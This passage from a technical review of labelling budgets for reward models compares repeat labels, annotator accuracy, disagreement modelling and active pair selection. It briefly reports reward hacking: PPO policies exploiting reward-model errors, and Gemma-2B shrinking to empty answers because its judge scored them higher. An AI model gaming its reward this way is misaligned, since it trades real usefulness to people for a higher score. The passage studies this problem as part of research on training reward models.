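Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also made the German rankings about twice as repeatable as unrestricted assignment did, at no extra cost. Side-by-side comparisons already have this advantage because one annotator reads both responses.

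Repeat ratings matter more when someone needs an accurate score for a single item. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which concluded that a translation needs at least 15 crowdworker ratings for a score close to the truth.

### What a second label adds

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, directly measured the value of a second label. They used three collections of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The gains in the table are reductions in log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the hidden label.

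| Collection | Gain from the first label | Gain from the second label | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 | 38% |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 | 32% |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 | 38% |

On IEMOCAP, the first label multiplied the typical probability of the correct answer by about 1.8, and the second multiplied it by another 1.25, so by this measure a second label was worth roughly a third as much as a first. A second label is therefore better value than a first label on a new item only if preparing the new item costs more than about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as a label. The theoretical break-even points for annotators who are right 75% to 84% of the time are in the same range.

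The researchers also compared two ways to divide a fixed budget of labels: spreading them evenly across utterances, or putting three on some utterances and none on the rest. The task was to predict all three labels on the next utterance from whatever labels the previous one had. They tried five budgets, from 0.5 to 2.5 labels per utterance, on each of the three collections. Spreading them evenly worked better in all 15 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

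The test somewhat favoured spreading labels, because the score covered every utterance, including those that received no labels under the concentrated plan. Concentrating labels can also work if a developer knows where to put them. A policy that predicted which utterances would benefit most from extra labels beat an even spread at all five budgets on IEMOCAP and M3ED, but not on EmoWOZ.

### From these tests to reward models

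Neither study trained a reward model. The case for spreading labels is probably stronger in training, because a reward model also has to learn about new subjects. But Riley and colleagues used experts, and warn that their advice may not suit less experienced raters, whose errors could be larger.

The emotion study is further from preference training. Its annotators chose among six or seven emotions, so a second label could reveal an entirely different reading of the utterance, whereas a second verdict on a pair usually just agrees or disagrees with the first. The value of labels also depended strongly on the task. On IEMOCAP, the utterances with the largest errors in one prediction task were mostly different from those with the largest errors in the other. The rank correlation between the two tasks' errors was 0.27 with no labels and 0.01 with one.

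Repeat labels can also be used to filter examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chat models for a social product. The models had to learn when to add an image to a conversation, which is partly a matter of taste. More than one reviewer judged each example, and the developers kept only examples with high agreement on whether an image was appropriate and whether its description fitted the conversation. A developer who does this pays for the extra labels and the discarded examples, and loses the cases on which people's tastes differ.

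The case for repeat labels is stronger for a test set than for a training set. If single labels are right 84% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 84% of them. It would agree with about 93% of majority votes from three annotators. A test set is also much smaller, so the developer can afford to label it several times.

### Paying for better annotators

A developer can pay for more accurate labels instead of more labels. Sun, Shen and Ton varied accuracy and quantity separately, using public reward models as simulated annotators. They added random errors to the annotators' verdicts, mostly on pairs close in quality. One series used 40,000 labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. Another fixed the annotators' skill and used 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 labels. The researchers then used each reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of 500 responses, and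 scored the choice with the simulated annotator.

In experiments comparing the usual Bradley-Terry training with an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors became more common, both methods got worse, but the classifiers declined less. The classifiers also did better at every quantity of labels in the series that varied the number of labels. A developer with noisy labels may therefore recover some of the loss by changing the training method, without any additional annotation.

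The (2*p* − 1)² rule gives a rough idea of how much more a developer should pay for more accurate labels. For example, a label from someone who is wrong 15% of the time is worth about twice as much as one from someone who is wrong 25% of the time.

| Current error rate | Better annotators' error rate | Highest price worth paying, relative to current labels |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 25% | 4.3 times |
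| 25% | 15% | 2.0 times |
| 15% | 10% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 5% | 1.3 times |

The calculation assumes that comparisons cost nothing to prepare and that errors are equally common on every pair. Preparation costs would justify paying more for accurate labels, because an inaccurate label also wastes a prepared comparison. If errors are concentrated on close pairs, accurate labels are probably worth less, because those errors do little harm.

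Hiring better annotators can also be cheaper than collecting repeat labels. Taking the majority of three labels reduces a 25% error rate to about 16%, but it triples the labelling cost. A developer who can hire annotators with a 15% error rate at twice the price gets slightly more accurate labels for less money.

Some labels are poor because of the pairs being compared rather than the annotators. In another experiment, Sun, Shen and Ton generated ten responses to each prompt and compared either the best with the worst or the two in the middle. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to choose better responses than the language model already gave. The researchers used the same reward model to select the pairs and label them, so a developer with human annotators would need a rough reward model before labelling began to select pairs this way.

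*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares quality with quantity on a much larger scale. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. With 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

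Random errors can't easily explain why 12 million pairs had so little effect. Even with a 38% error rate, the pairs would be worth about 690,000 perfect labels under the (2*p* − 1)² rule. More likely, they repeated one another, covered the wrong material or shared a consistent bias. Averaging repeat labels from the same annotators wouldn't fix any of these problems. The largest gains came from a second stage of curation, which was automatic, so human effort alone doesn't explain the result.

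### Disagreement as information

All these calculations assume that one response is better and that annotators sometimes choose the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

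The researchers then worked out why people had disagreed, using 50 examples from each dataset. One disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

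More than 75% of disagreements involved factors like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned the causes, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, most of the disagreements involved legitimate differences, and collecting a third or fifth label doesn't help when a comparison has no right answer.

Buying more labels isn't enough to teach a reward model about these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority verdict for each pair or on every individual label. They measured how often each model agreed with individual annotators and how well it identified pairs on which people strongly disagreed. The second score is the probability that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5.

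| Reward model | Agreement, MultiPref | Identifying divisive pairs, MultiPref | Agreement, HelpSteer2 | Identifying divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, every label | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident, even on pairs where people agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted probability of the model's preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it can represent disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together, which is also how it represents two responses of equal quality.

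The mean-and-variance model predicts the average reward for each response and how much people's opinions of it vary. It was better at finding divisive pairs and no less accurate. In principle, a developer could buy repeat labels for part of the data, train such a model on them and use it to flag divisive pairs in the rest. But a score of about 0.6 is too low for the model to replace repeat human labels when the decision matters.

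Estimating how common disagreement is takes far fewer labels. If a developer collects four labels on each of 400 randomly chosen comparisons and people disagree on 39% of them, the estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Those 1,600 labels would be less than 3% of the 60,000 in the wide plan.

Keeping the individual verdicts is important. In the emotion study, Wen, Zhang and Tan compared predictions based on the full split of labels with predictions based only on the leading emotion. With only the leading emotion, adding a third label made predictions worse on all three collections. With the full split, the third label improved predictions on two collections and made no clear difference on the other.

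### Separating quality from controversy

Predicting variance from comparisons alone is harder than it looks. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe each response by an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

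where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every *r* and every *s* leaves the probability unchanged, so no number of pairwise labels can fix the scale of either.

Their solution is to label individual responses as bad, normal or good. This gives two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who place the response above each threshold. Then

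$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad\qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people rate a response above the lower threshold and 16% rate it above the upper one, then *r* is 0 and *s* is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, *r* is still 0 but *s* is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but opinions of the second vary twice as much.

Fang and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on several datasets in which annotators disagreed. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for two of the datasets.

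| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, share of votes for each response | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, comparisons only | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, with quality labels | 80.4% | 83.8% |

The quality labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not from people. The other reward models didn't have these labels, so some of the improvement may come from copying DeepSeek's judgment. A fair test for a human feedback budget would give the other models additional comparisons that cost as much as the quality labels.

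It's also unclear whether vote shares are better than majority verdicts, since each did better on one dataset. The difference was clearer when the researchers trained policies with PPO and scored them with a separate reward model. Policies trained on the majority-verdict model soon deteriorated as they learned to exploit its errors, as did those trained on the mean-and-variance model without quality labels. The researchers don't report the same rapid decline for policies trained on the vote-share model. This suggests that repeat labels can make a reward model harder to exploit even if they don't make it more accurate on a benchmark.

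A developer who knows the variance can also use it to choose between responses. When the researchers picked the best of several responses, subtracting a penalty for high variance from each response's score led to better choices on average. The penalty favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

### Strength ratings, reasons and edits

An annotator can also say how much better one response is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer this from the time people take to decide, since quick decisions often indicate strong preferences. Their method works in three steps:

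1. Group the comparisons by annotator, because some people are always faster than others. Text complexity can also define the groups.
2. Rank the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model to give the chosen response the higher reward, with larger differences for faster decisions.

In tests with simulated annotators, training that used response times matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the information in the times. Software can record response times for free, but for long responses they may mostly reflect reading time. The simulations also used small networks and artificial data, so the saving with real annotators could be quite different.

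These figures give a rough limit on how much time to spend collecting explicit strength ratings. If a rating were as informative as the simulated response times, a label that included one would be worth 1.2 to 1.6 plain labels. If a plain label takes a minute, the rating would have to add less than about 12 to 38 seconds to be worthwhile.

In one experiment with human data, ratings of preference strength didn't noticeably improve a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on MultiPref, using annotators' ratings of whether a response was slightly or significantly better. It agreed with individual annotators 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts without strength ratings. The ratings may have helped the mean-and-variance model identify divisive pairs.

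Written reasons and edits must also be useful enough to justify the annotator time they take. In the study of feedback on text spans, marking passages added only about 9% to the time per comparison, so the marks are worthwhile if they make a comparison at least 9% more useful. A written explanation that doubled the time would have to add as much value as a second comparison. Detail is easiest to justify for long responses, where the annotator has already spent several minutes reading.

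### Ground-truth labels or preferences

For some questions, a developer can pay to find out the right answer instead of asking which of two answers is better. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to divide a budget between these two kinds of feedback. In one example, two AI models estimate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can either quickly say which estimate seems closer or carry out an expensive investigation to find the true risk.

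Suppose two models estimate an item's risk at 0.3 and 0.5, and the moderator says 0.5 is closer. The true risk must be above 0.4, but it could be 0.45 or 0.95. More comparisons like this don't show how far off the models are. Dong and colleagues prove that if true labels contain information that preferences lack, the variance of the final estimate grows without limit as the share of items with true labels approaches zero, so some true labels are needed however cheap the preferences are.

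Preferences can still be worth buying. If ρ is the cost of a true label divided by the cost of a preference, the best plan includes some preferences whenever

$$\rho > \frac{\text{information gained from a true label}}{\text{information gained from a preference}}$$

If a true label provides four times as much information as a cheaper label but costs ten times as much, the developer should buy both kinds. This version of the rule applies when the developer chooses items for labelling at random.

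Dong and colleagues tested their method by estimating how politeness is related to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 provided the cheap estimates, and the researchers assumed that a true score cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. Their mixed plan gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores. But they calculated the preferences from the human scores, so they did not test the effect of annotator mistakes, which would make each preference less useful.

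The analysis is about estimating a statistic, not training a reward model, so it applies most directly to testing, such as estimating how often a model's medical answers are correct. The argument for buying some true labels probably carries over to training on factual questions, because a comparison between two wrong answers doesn't show that both are wrong. The argument doesn't apply to poems or personal advice, where there may be no correct answer.

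## Experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

A developer can also try to save labels through active selection, which uses the model's own estimates to choose comparisons. Two experiments on whether this works had conflicting results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained on 200,000. A month later, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain over choosing pairs at random. Neither team paid people for labels. The teams also measured uncertainty in very different ways, and part of Google DeepMind's tenfold saving came from updating the model more often.

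### Uncertainty from an ensemble

DeepMind's approach began with an experiment that trained only a reward model and left the language model unchanged. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt. A selection rule picked two of them for comparison. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences simulated the human annotator. When a pair was repeated, it picked the same response only 62% of the time on average.

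To measure uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of ten small networks, each of which predicted rewards from Gemini Nano's embeddings. The networks started with different random weights. They made similar predictions about responses like those the annotator had already judged, and different ones about unfamiliar responses. The best selection rule, double Thompson sampling, works like this:

1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the response it scores highest.
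2. Pick a network at random again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If both steps give the same response, repeat the second step up to 30 times, then take a random response instead.
4. Send the two responses to the annotator and retrain the networks on the verdicts.

Both responses usually have some chance of being the best of the 100, so the rule spends few labels on poor ones.

To test each reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of 100 new responses and measured the chosen response's win rate against Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. The saving grew with the number of labels. The best rule without an ensemble, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards, did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

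They also tried infomax, which chooses the pair whose predicted winner varies most across networks. It did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that infomax collects information whether or not it helps to identify good responses. For example, it may refine the score of a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

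Asghari and colleagues trained the language model as well, a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 different prompts and collected one comparison on each. The prompts covered writing, coding, maths and many other subjects. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, and also calculated the win rates against the starting model on 1,000 separate prompts. They compared four algorithms:

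| Algorithm | Source of responses | Time of training | Pair sent to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch on all labels so far | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Two random responses out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Every 64 labels | The most disputed pair among sixteen responses |

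The information-directed algorithm uses an ensemble of 100 members. Each member combines two small networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the labels. In regions with many labels, the trained networks compensate for the random ones and the members make similar predictions. In regions with few labels, the random networks make the members' predictions differ. The extra parameters add well under 5% to the size of the reward model.

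Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm chooses the pair with the largest variance in these predictions:

$$\max_{Y,\,Y'}\; \operatorname{Var}_{z}\left[p_z(Y \text{ beats } Y')\right]$$

Here *z* is the number of the ensemble member, from 1 to 100. Suppose that in one pair, all the members give the first response a 50% chance of being preferred. In another pair, half of them give it 20% and the other half 80%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The first pair is a known near-tie, so labeling it would teach the model very little. Labeling the second would show which members are closer to the truth.

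In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least disputed pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most disputed is "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection could easily choose the first pair for labeling.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the offline one with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate *w* after *n* labels with the formula

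$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants for each algorithm. If both curves follow this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the other algorithm grows as a power of that algorithm's labels. The measured and projected savings imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, although a model with 9 billion parameters may reach its limit long before then. The offline side of the projection requires 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had training prompts.

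### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold saving compares the most elaborate algorithm with the simplest, so it can't be credited to selection alone. Going from offline to online training changes several things at once:

- The annotator judges the current policy's responses instead of the starting model's.
- For each labelled prompt, the policy also learns from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of sixteen. It then does the same on a new batch of prompts without labels. The offline algorithm trains the policy on random pairs.
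- A small "affirmative nudge" prevents the collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. Normally, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a training signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15.

Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of selection much better, because both update after every 64 labels and draw 16 responses to each prompt. The information-directed algorithm's reward model also has a more complex output layer, but the same layer didn't help the other algorithms.

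Asghari and colleagues plot all four win rates but give a multiple only for the total saving. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the graph shows that periodic and online training help but don't close the gap. Selection therefore seems to add a substantial saving, though less than the full factor of ten. For instance, if online training alone cut the number of labels by a factor of three, selection would need to cut it only by another factor of 3.3.

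The simulator is a further reason for caution, because the same reward model labels the training data and scores the final policy. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors would therefore also appear to improve.

A likely reason for the return to infomax, which double Thompson sampling beat in 2024, is that the policy now improves during the run. In 2024, the 100 responses always came from the same weak model, and infomax could use many labels on poor ones. An improving policy produces fewer poor responses, so a label on the most disputed pair is more likely to be useful.

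### No gain over random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested selection in online DPO, which collects labels on the current policy's responses during training. They used four models with about 2 billion to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5, and the model that labelled the training data in each run also measured the win rate.

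Their rule chooses both prompts and pairs:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Calculate each prompt's entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to its own responses. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
3. On those prompts, calculate the difference between the responses' implicit rewards, the rewards that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. Label the pairs with the largest differences.

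Neither step measures uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems are possible, even if the model can predict perfectly which ones people will prefer. The formula as written also sums over every word, so it gives higher scores to prompts with long answers. Implicit rewards compare the policy with its starting point, so every difference in reward is zero when training begins, and the last step can't rank the pairs.

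Later, the rule selects pairs for which the policy already predicts the winner with high confidence. DPO gives such a pair little weight if the label matches the prediction. At a reward difference of 3, the weight is 0.05 if the label matches and 0.95 if it doesn't. If the policy's predicted probabilities are accurate, mismatches are rare and the average weight is only 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with equal rewards.

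Oh and colleagues modelled their large-difference rule on a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues, but *CoAct* (2026) describes that method as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty. A failure of the large-difference rule is therefore not evidence against choosing close or disputed pairs.

The results were worse for selection than the phrase "no gain" suggests. The table shows win rates against each model's starting point.

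| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
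| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random pairs also did better with the other two versions of GPT-5 on the instruction task. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved very little under either method, so there was little learning for a better rule for choosing pairs to speed up.

Selection sometimes protected models from collapse. On harmlessness, with the reward model Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but didn't fall with selected pairs. The random runs varied so much that a collapse in one of the three could account for the whole drop. In one example of a collapse, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70% because Beaver scored empty responses higher than the original answers.

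Selecting which pairs to label didn't reliably prevent large drops. On harmlessness, random pairs led to drops of more than 9 points in three of the twelve combinations of model and judge, while selected pairs led to none. But on the instruction task with reward models as judges, both methods led to drops that large in three of six combinations.

Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 for random pairs. Oh and colleagues consider this 20-fold increase hard to justify. They are right if labels are free, but with human annotators the bigger problem is that this rule saved no labels. The extra 172 seconds on one H200 chip would cost about 19 cents at $4 an hour, so if a human label costs a dollar, selection would pay for itself by saving one label every five or six cycles.

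### Pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared many selection rules on the same prompts, which makes it the most useful experiment for explaining the disagreement. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 models wrote responses and a rule chose two of them. A large language model labelled the pair by scoring each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers then used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

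Two of the rules are new. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) uses the ensemble's uncertainty to draw two plausible sets of rewards, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, as estimated by the ensemble. The table gives improvements over the starting model in percentage points.

| Rule | Responses it pairs | DPO model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
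|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that could be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | Probably good and probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice when used with DPO, although both had worked well at DeepMind. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong responses, and DPO learns little from the small difference between them. For the reward model, infomax was 1.9 points better than random choice, just below the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant.

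With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules produced a better model than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset. With IPO and SimPO, two other preference-training algorithms, random pairs did much better than with DPO, but only in large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best rules.

DeltaQwen uses no labels, because it always treats the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. Yet it gave the largest DPO improvement, mostly because of one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. DPO can therefore gain a lot from imitating good responses and avoiding bad ones, even when the better response is known in advance. A developer who selects obvious pairs may be paying annotators for preferences that could be inferred from the model sizes.

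The reward model's performance is a better indication of how useful the labels are. By that measure, DeltaUCB did best and DeltaQwen did far worse than random choice. DeltaQwen's responses always come from the same two models, and the reward model probably needs more varied comparisons.

### Choosing prompts

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* studies which prompts to use. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses, and a reward model predicts how likely each response is to beat each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from 50%. It is 0 if every pair is a predicted tie, 0.16 if every pair has a predicted split of 90 to 10, and at most 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the answers are nearly the same. "How to hack a computer?" can have high variance because some responses comply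 and others refuse.

Preference variance, which is high when one reward model predicts clear winners, differs from the ensemble variance that DeepMind used. Ensemble variance is high when several reward models predict different winners for the same pair, a sign that they lack information about it.

A theorem about DPO motivates seeking contrast. For a given prompt, the size of the training update is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. This bound rules out large updates on prompts with almost no variance, but it is a weak guide for other prompts because an eightfold drop in variance only halves the limit.

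The researchers trained some models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance and others on a random half. For each prompt, they used the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest as the training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Prompts | Highest-variance half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% |
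| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% |

The gains are consistent but small. On two other datasets, this rule also outperformed choosing the prompts with the largest gap between any two responses' rewards, even when the prompts were chosen using a reward model with only 1 billion parameters.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, training on the highest-variance 10% of prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The labels come from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a language model judged the responses, so the result isn't evidence about human annotation, although the researchers call the labels human. A random 10% might also have come close, because DPO often stops improving before it has used all its data.

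### Ranking a fixed set of responses

The best rule can also depend on the budget. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores, without using a language model. A formula decided the result of each comparison, which could be a tie. They measured how closely each method's estimated scores correlated with the true ones.

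The paper's best method for small and medium budgets, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. It begins with random pairs, then pairs items in each later round to maximise *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the first item wins, which favours close matches. With around 550 comparisons, it beat both the Bradley-Terry model with random pairs and methods that compared all 4,950 possible pairs.

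The advantage disappeared with very large budgets. Comparing every pair repeatedly and counting wins became clearly better after about 15,000 comparisons, and random pairs with the Bradley-Terry model caught up after about 17,500. Swiss InfoGain had stopped by then, after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, because it could find no other informative pairs. A developer can prepare random pairs in advance but has to wait for verdicts before each new round of the tournament.

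These thresholds don't transfer to language-model training. Each of the 100 items appears 11 times with 550 comparisons and 350 times with 17,500, but in Asghari and colleagues' experiment the annotator compared the two responses to each prompt only once. The tournament results are more relevant to ranking a short list of finished models than to choosing training data.

### Why the results differ

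The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them cannot show which selection rule is best. The table below summarises what each rule chose and how it performed.

| Experiment | What the rule chose | Training method | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Responses | Reward model only | About a tenth as many labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Responses | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Better, but with no separate figure for selection |
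| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Online DPO | No consistent gain, and often worse |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Responses | DPO and a reward model | Much better when seeking large differences, worse for DPO when seeking uncertainty |
| *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* | Prompts | Offline DPO | 0.2 to 3.4 points better |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Pairs of abstract items | None | Better up to about 17,500 comparisons among 100 items |

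The training method is probably the main explanation. A reward model can apply what it learns from one label to thousands of other responses, so it benefits from labels that add new information. DPO trains the policy to imitate or avoid the labelled responses themselves, so an informative pair can still be a poor example. *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this directly, because infomax produced a good dataset for a reward model and a bad one for DPO from the same prompts and responses. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of their online algorithm.

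The pool of responses matters too. DRTS and Oh and colleagues' rule both look for large differences, but only DRTS worked. It chose from the responses of 30 models of very different sizes and judged them with an ensemble trained on labels. Oh and colleagues' rule chose from a single small model's samples and relied on that model's own probabilities. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to beat because a policy's samples are already so relevant. This can't be true in general, because Asghari and colleagues also sampled from the current policy and still gained from selection, though they had a much wider range of prompts and a better measure of uncertainty.

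Budget size seems less important. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found large gains with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, although Oh and colleagues' 10,000 examples may have been too few to detect a small advantage.

Real annotators often disagree for good reasons. A rule that maximises *p*(1 − *p*) will keep choosing a pair that splits them evenly, however many labels the pair already has. A rule that chooses pairs on which an ensemble's members disagree can move on, because the members can all learn from repeated labels that the split is 50–50. This is a strong argument for using an ensemble with human feedback, although none of these experiments tested it with people.

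Most of the gains also come from choosing responses, so they don't show how many prompts to cover. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, all four algorithms followed the wide plan with better pairs. The computer generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and the annotator compared only two of them. Zhao and Jun instead choose among prompts that each come with two fixed responses, and they report more accurate reward models than existing methods produced on real preference datasets. Asghari and colleagues suggest prompt selection for future research. It could matter most for rare dangerous requests like the one in Das and colleagues' counterexample, because a rule that chooses only responses can't prioritize a neglected prompt.

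## Experiments on spreading labels over rounds

Preference labels go out of date as the policy changes. If a developer buys every label at the start, the policy can exploit the reward model's growing errors late in training, so predicted rewards keep rising while people like the responses less. Labels on the latest responses can correct these errors, but each round requires waiting for new labels, retraining and testing, and coordinating annotators with engineers.

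### How a reward model goes out of date

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can fail on new responses even with unlimited labels on old ones. They assume that no reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit for the responses in the dataset. Suppose a simple reward model can only learn whether longer answers are better. The starting policy writes answers that are too short, so annotators prefer the longer ones. Once the policy writes long answers, extra length is padding, but a million more comparisons of short answers would still teach the reward model to favour length.

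Evidence from human annotators comes from *CharacterFlywheel*, the report on Meta's social chat models. The developers collected comparisons in batches and trained each new reward model on all the data so far. *CharacterFlywheel* gives these accuracies for four batches from late 2024:

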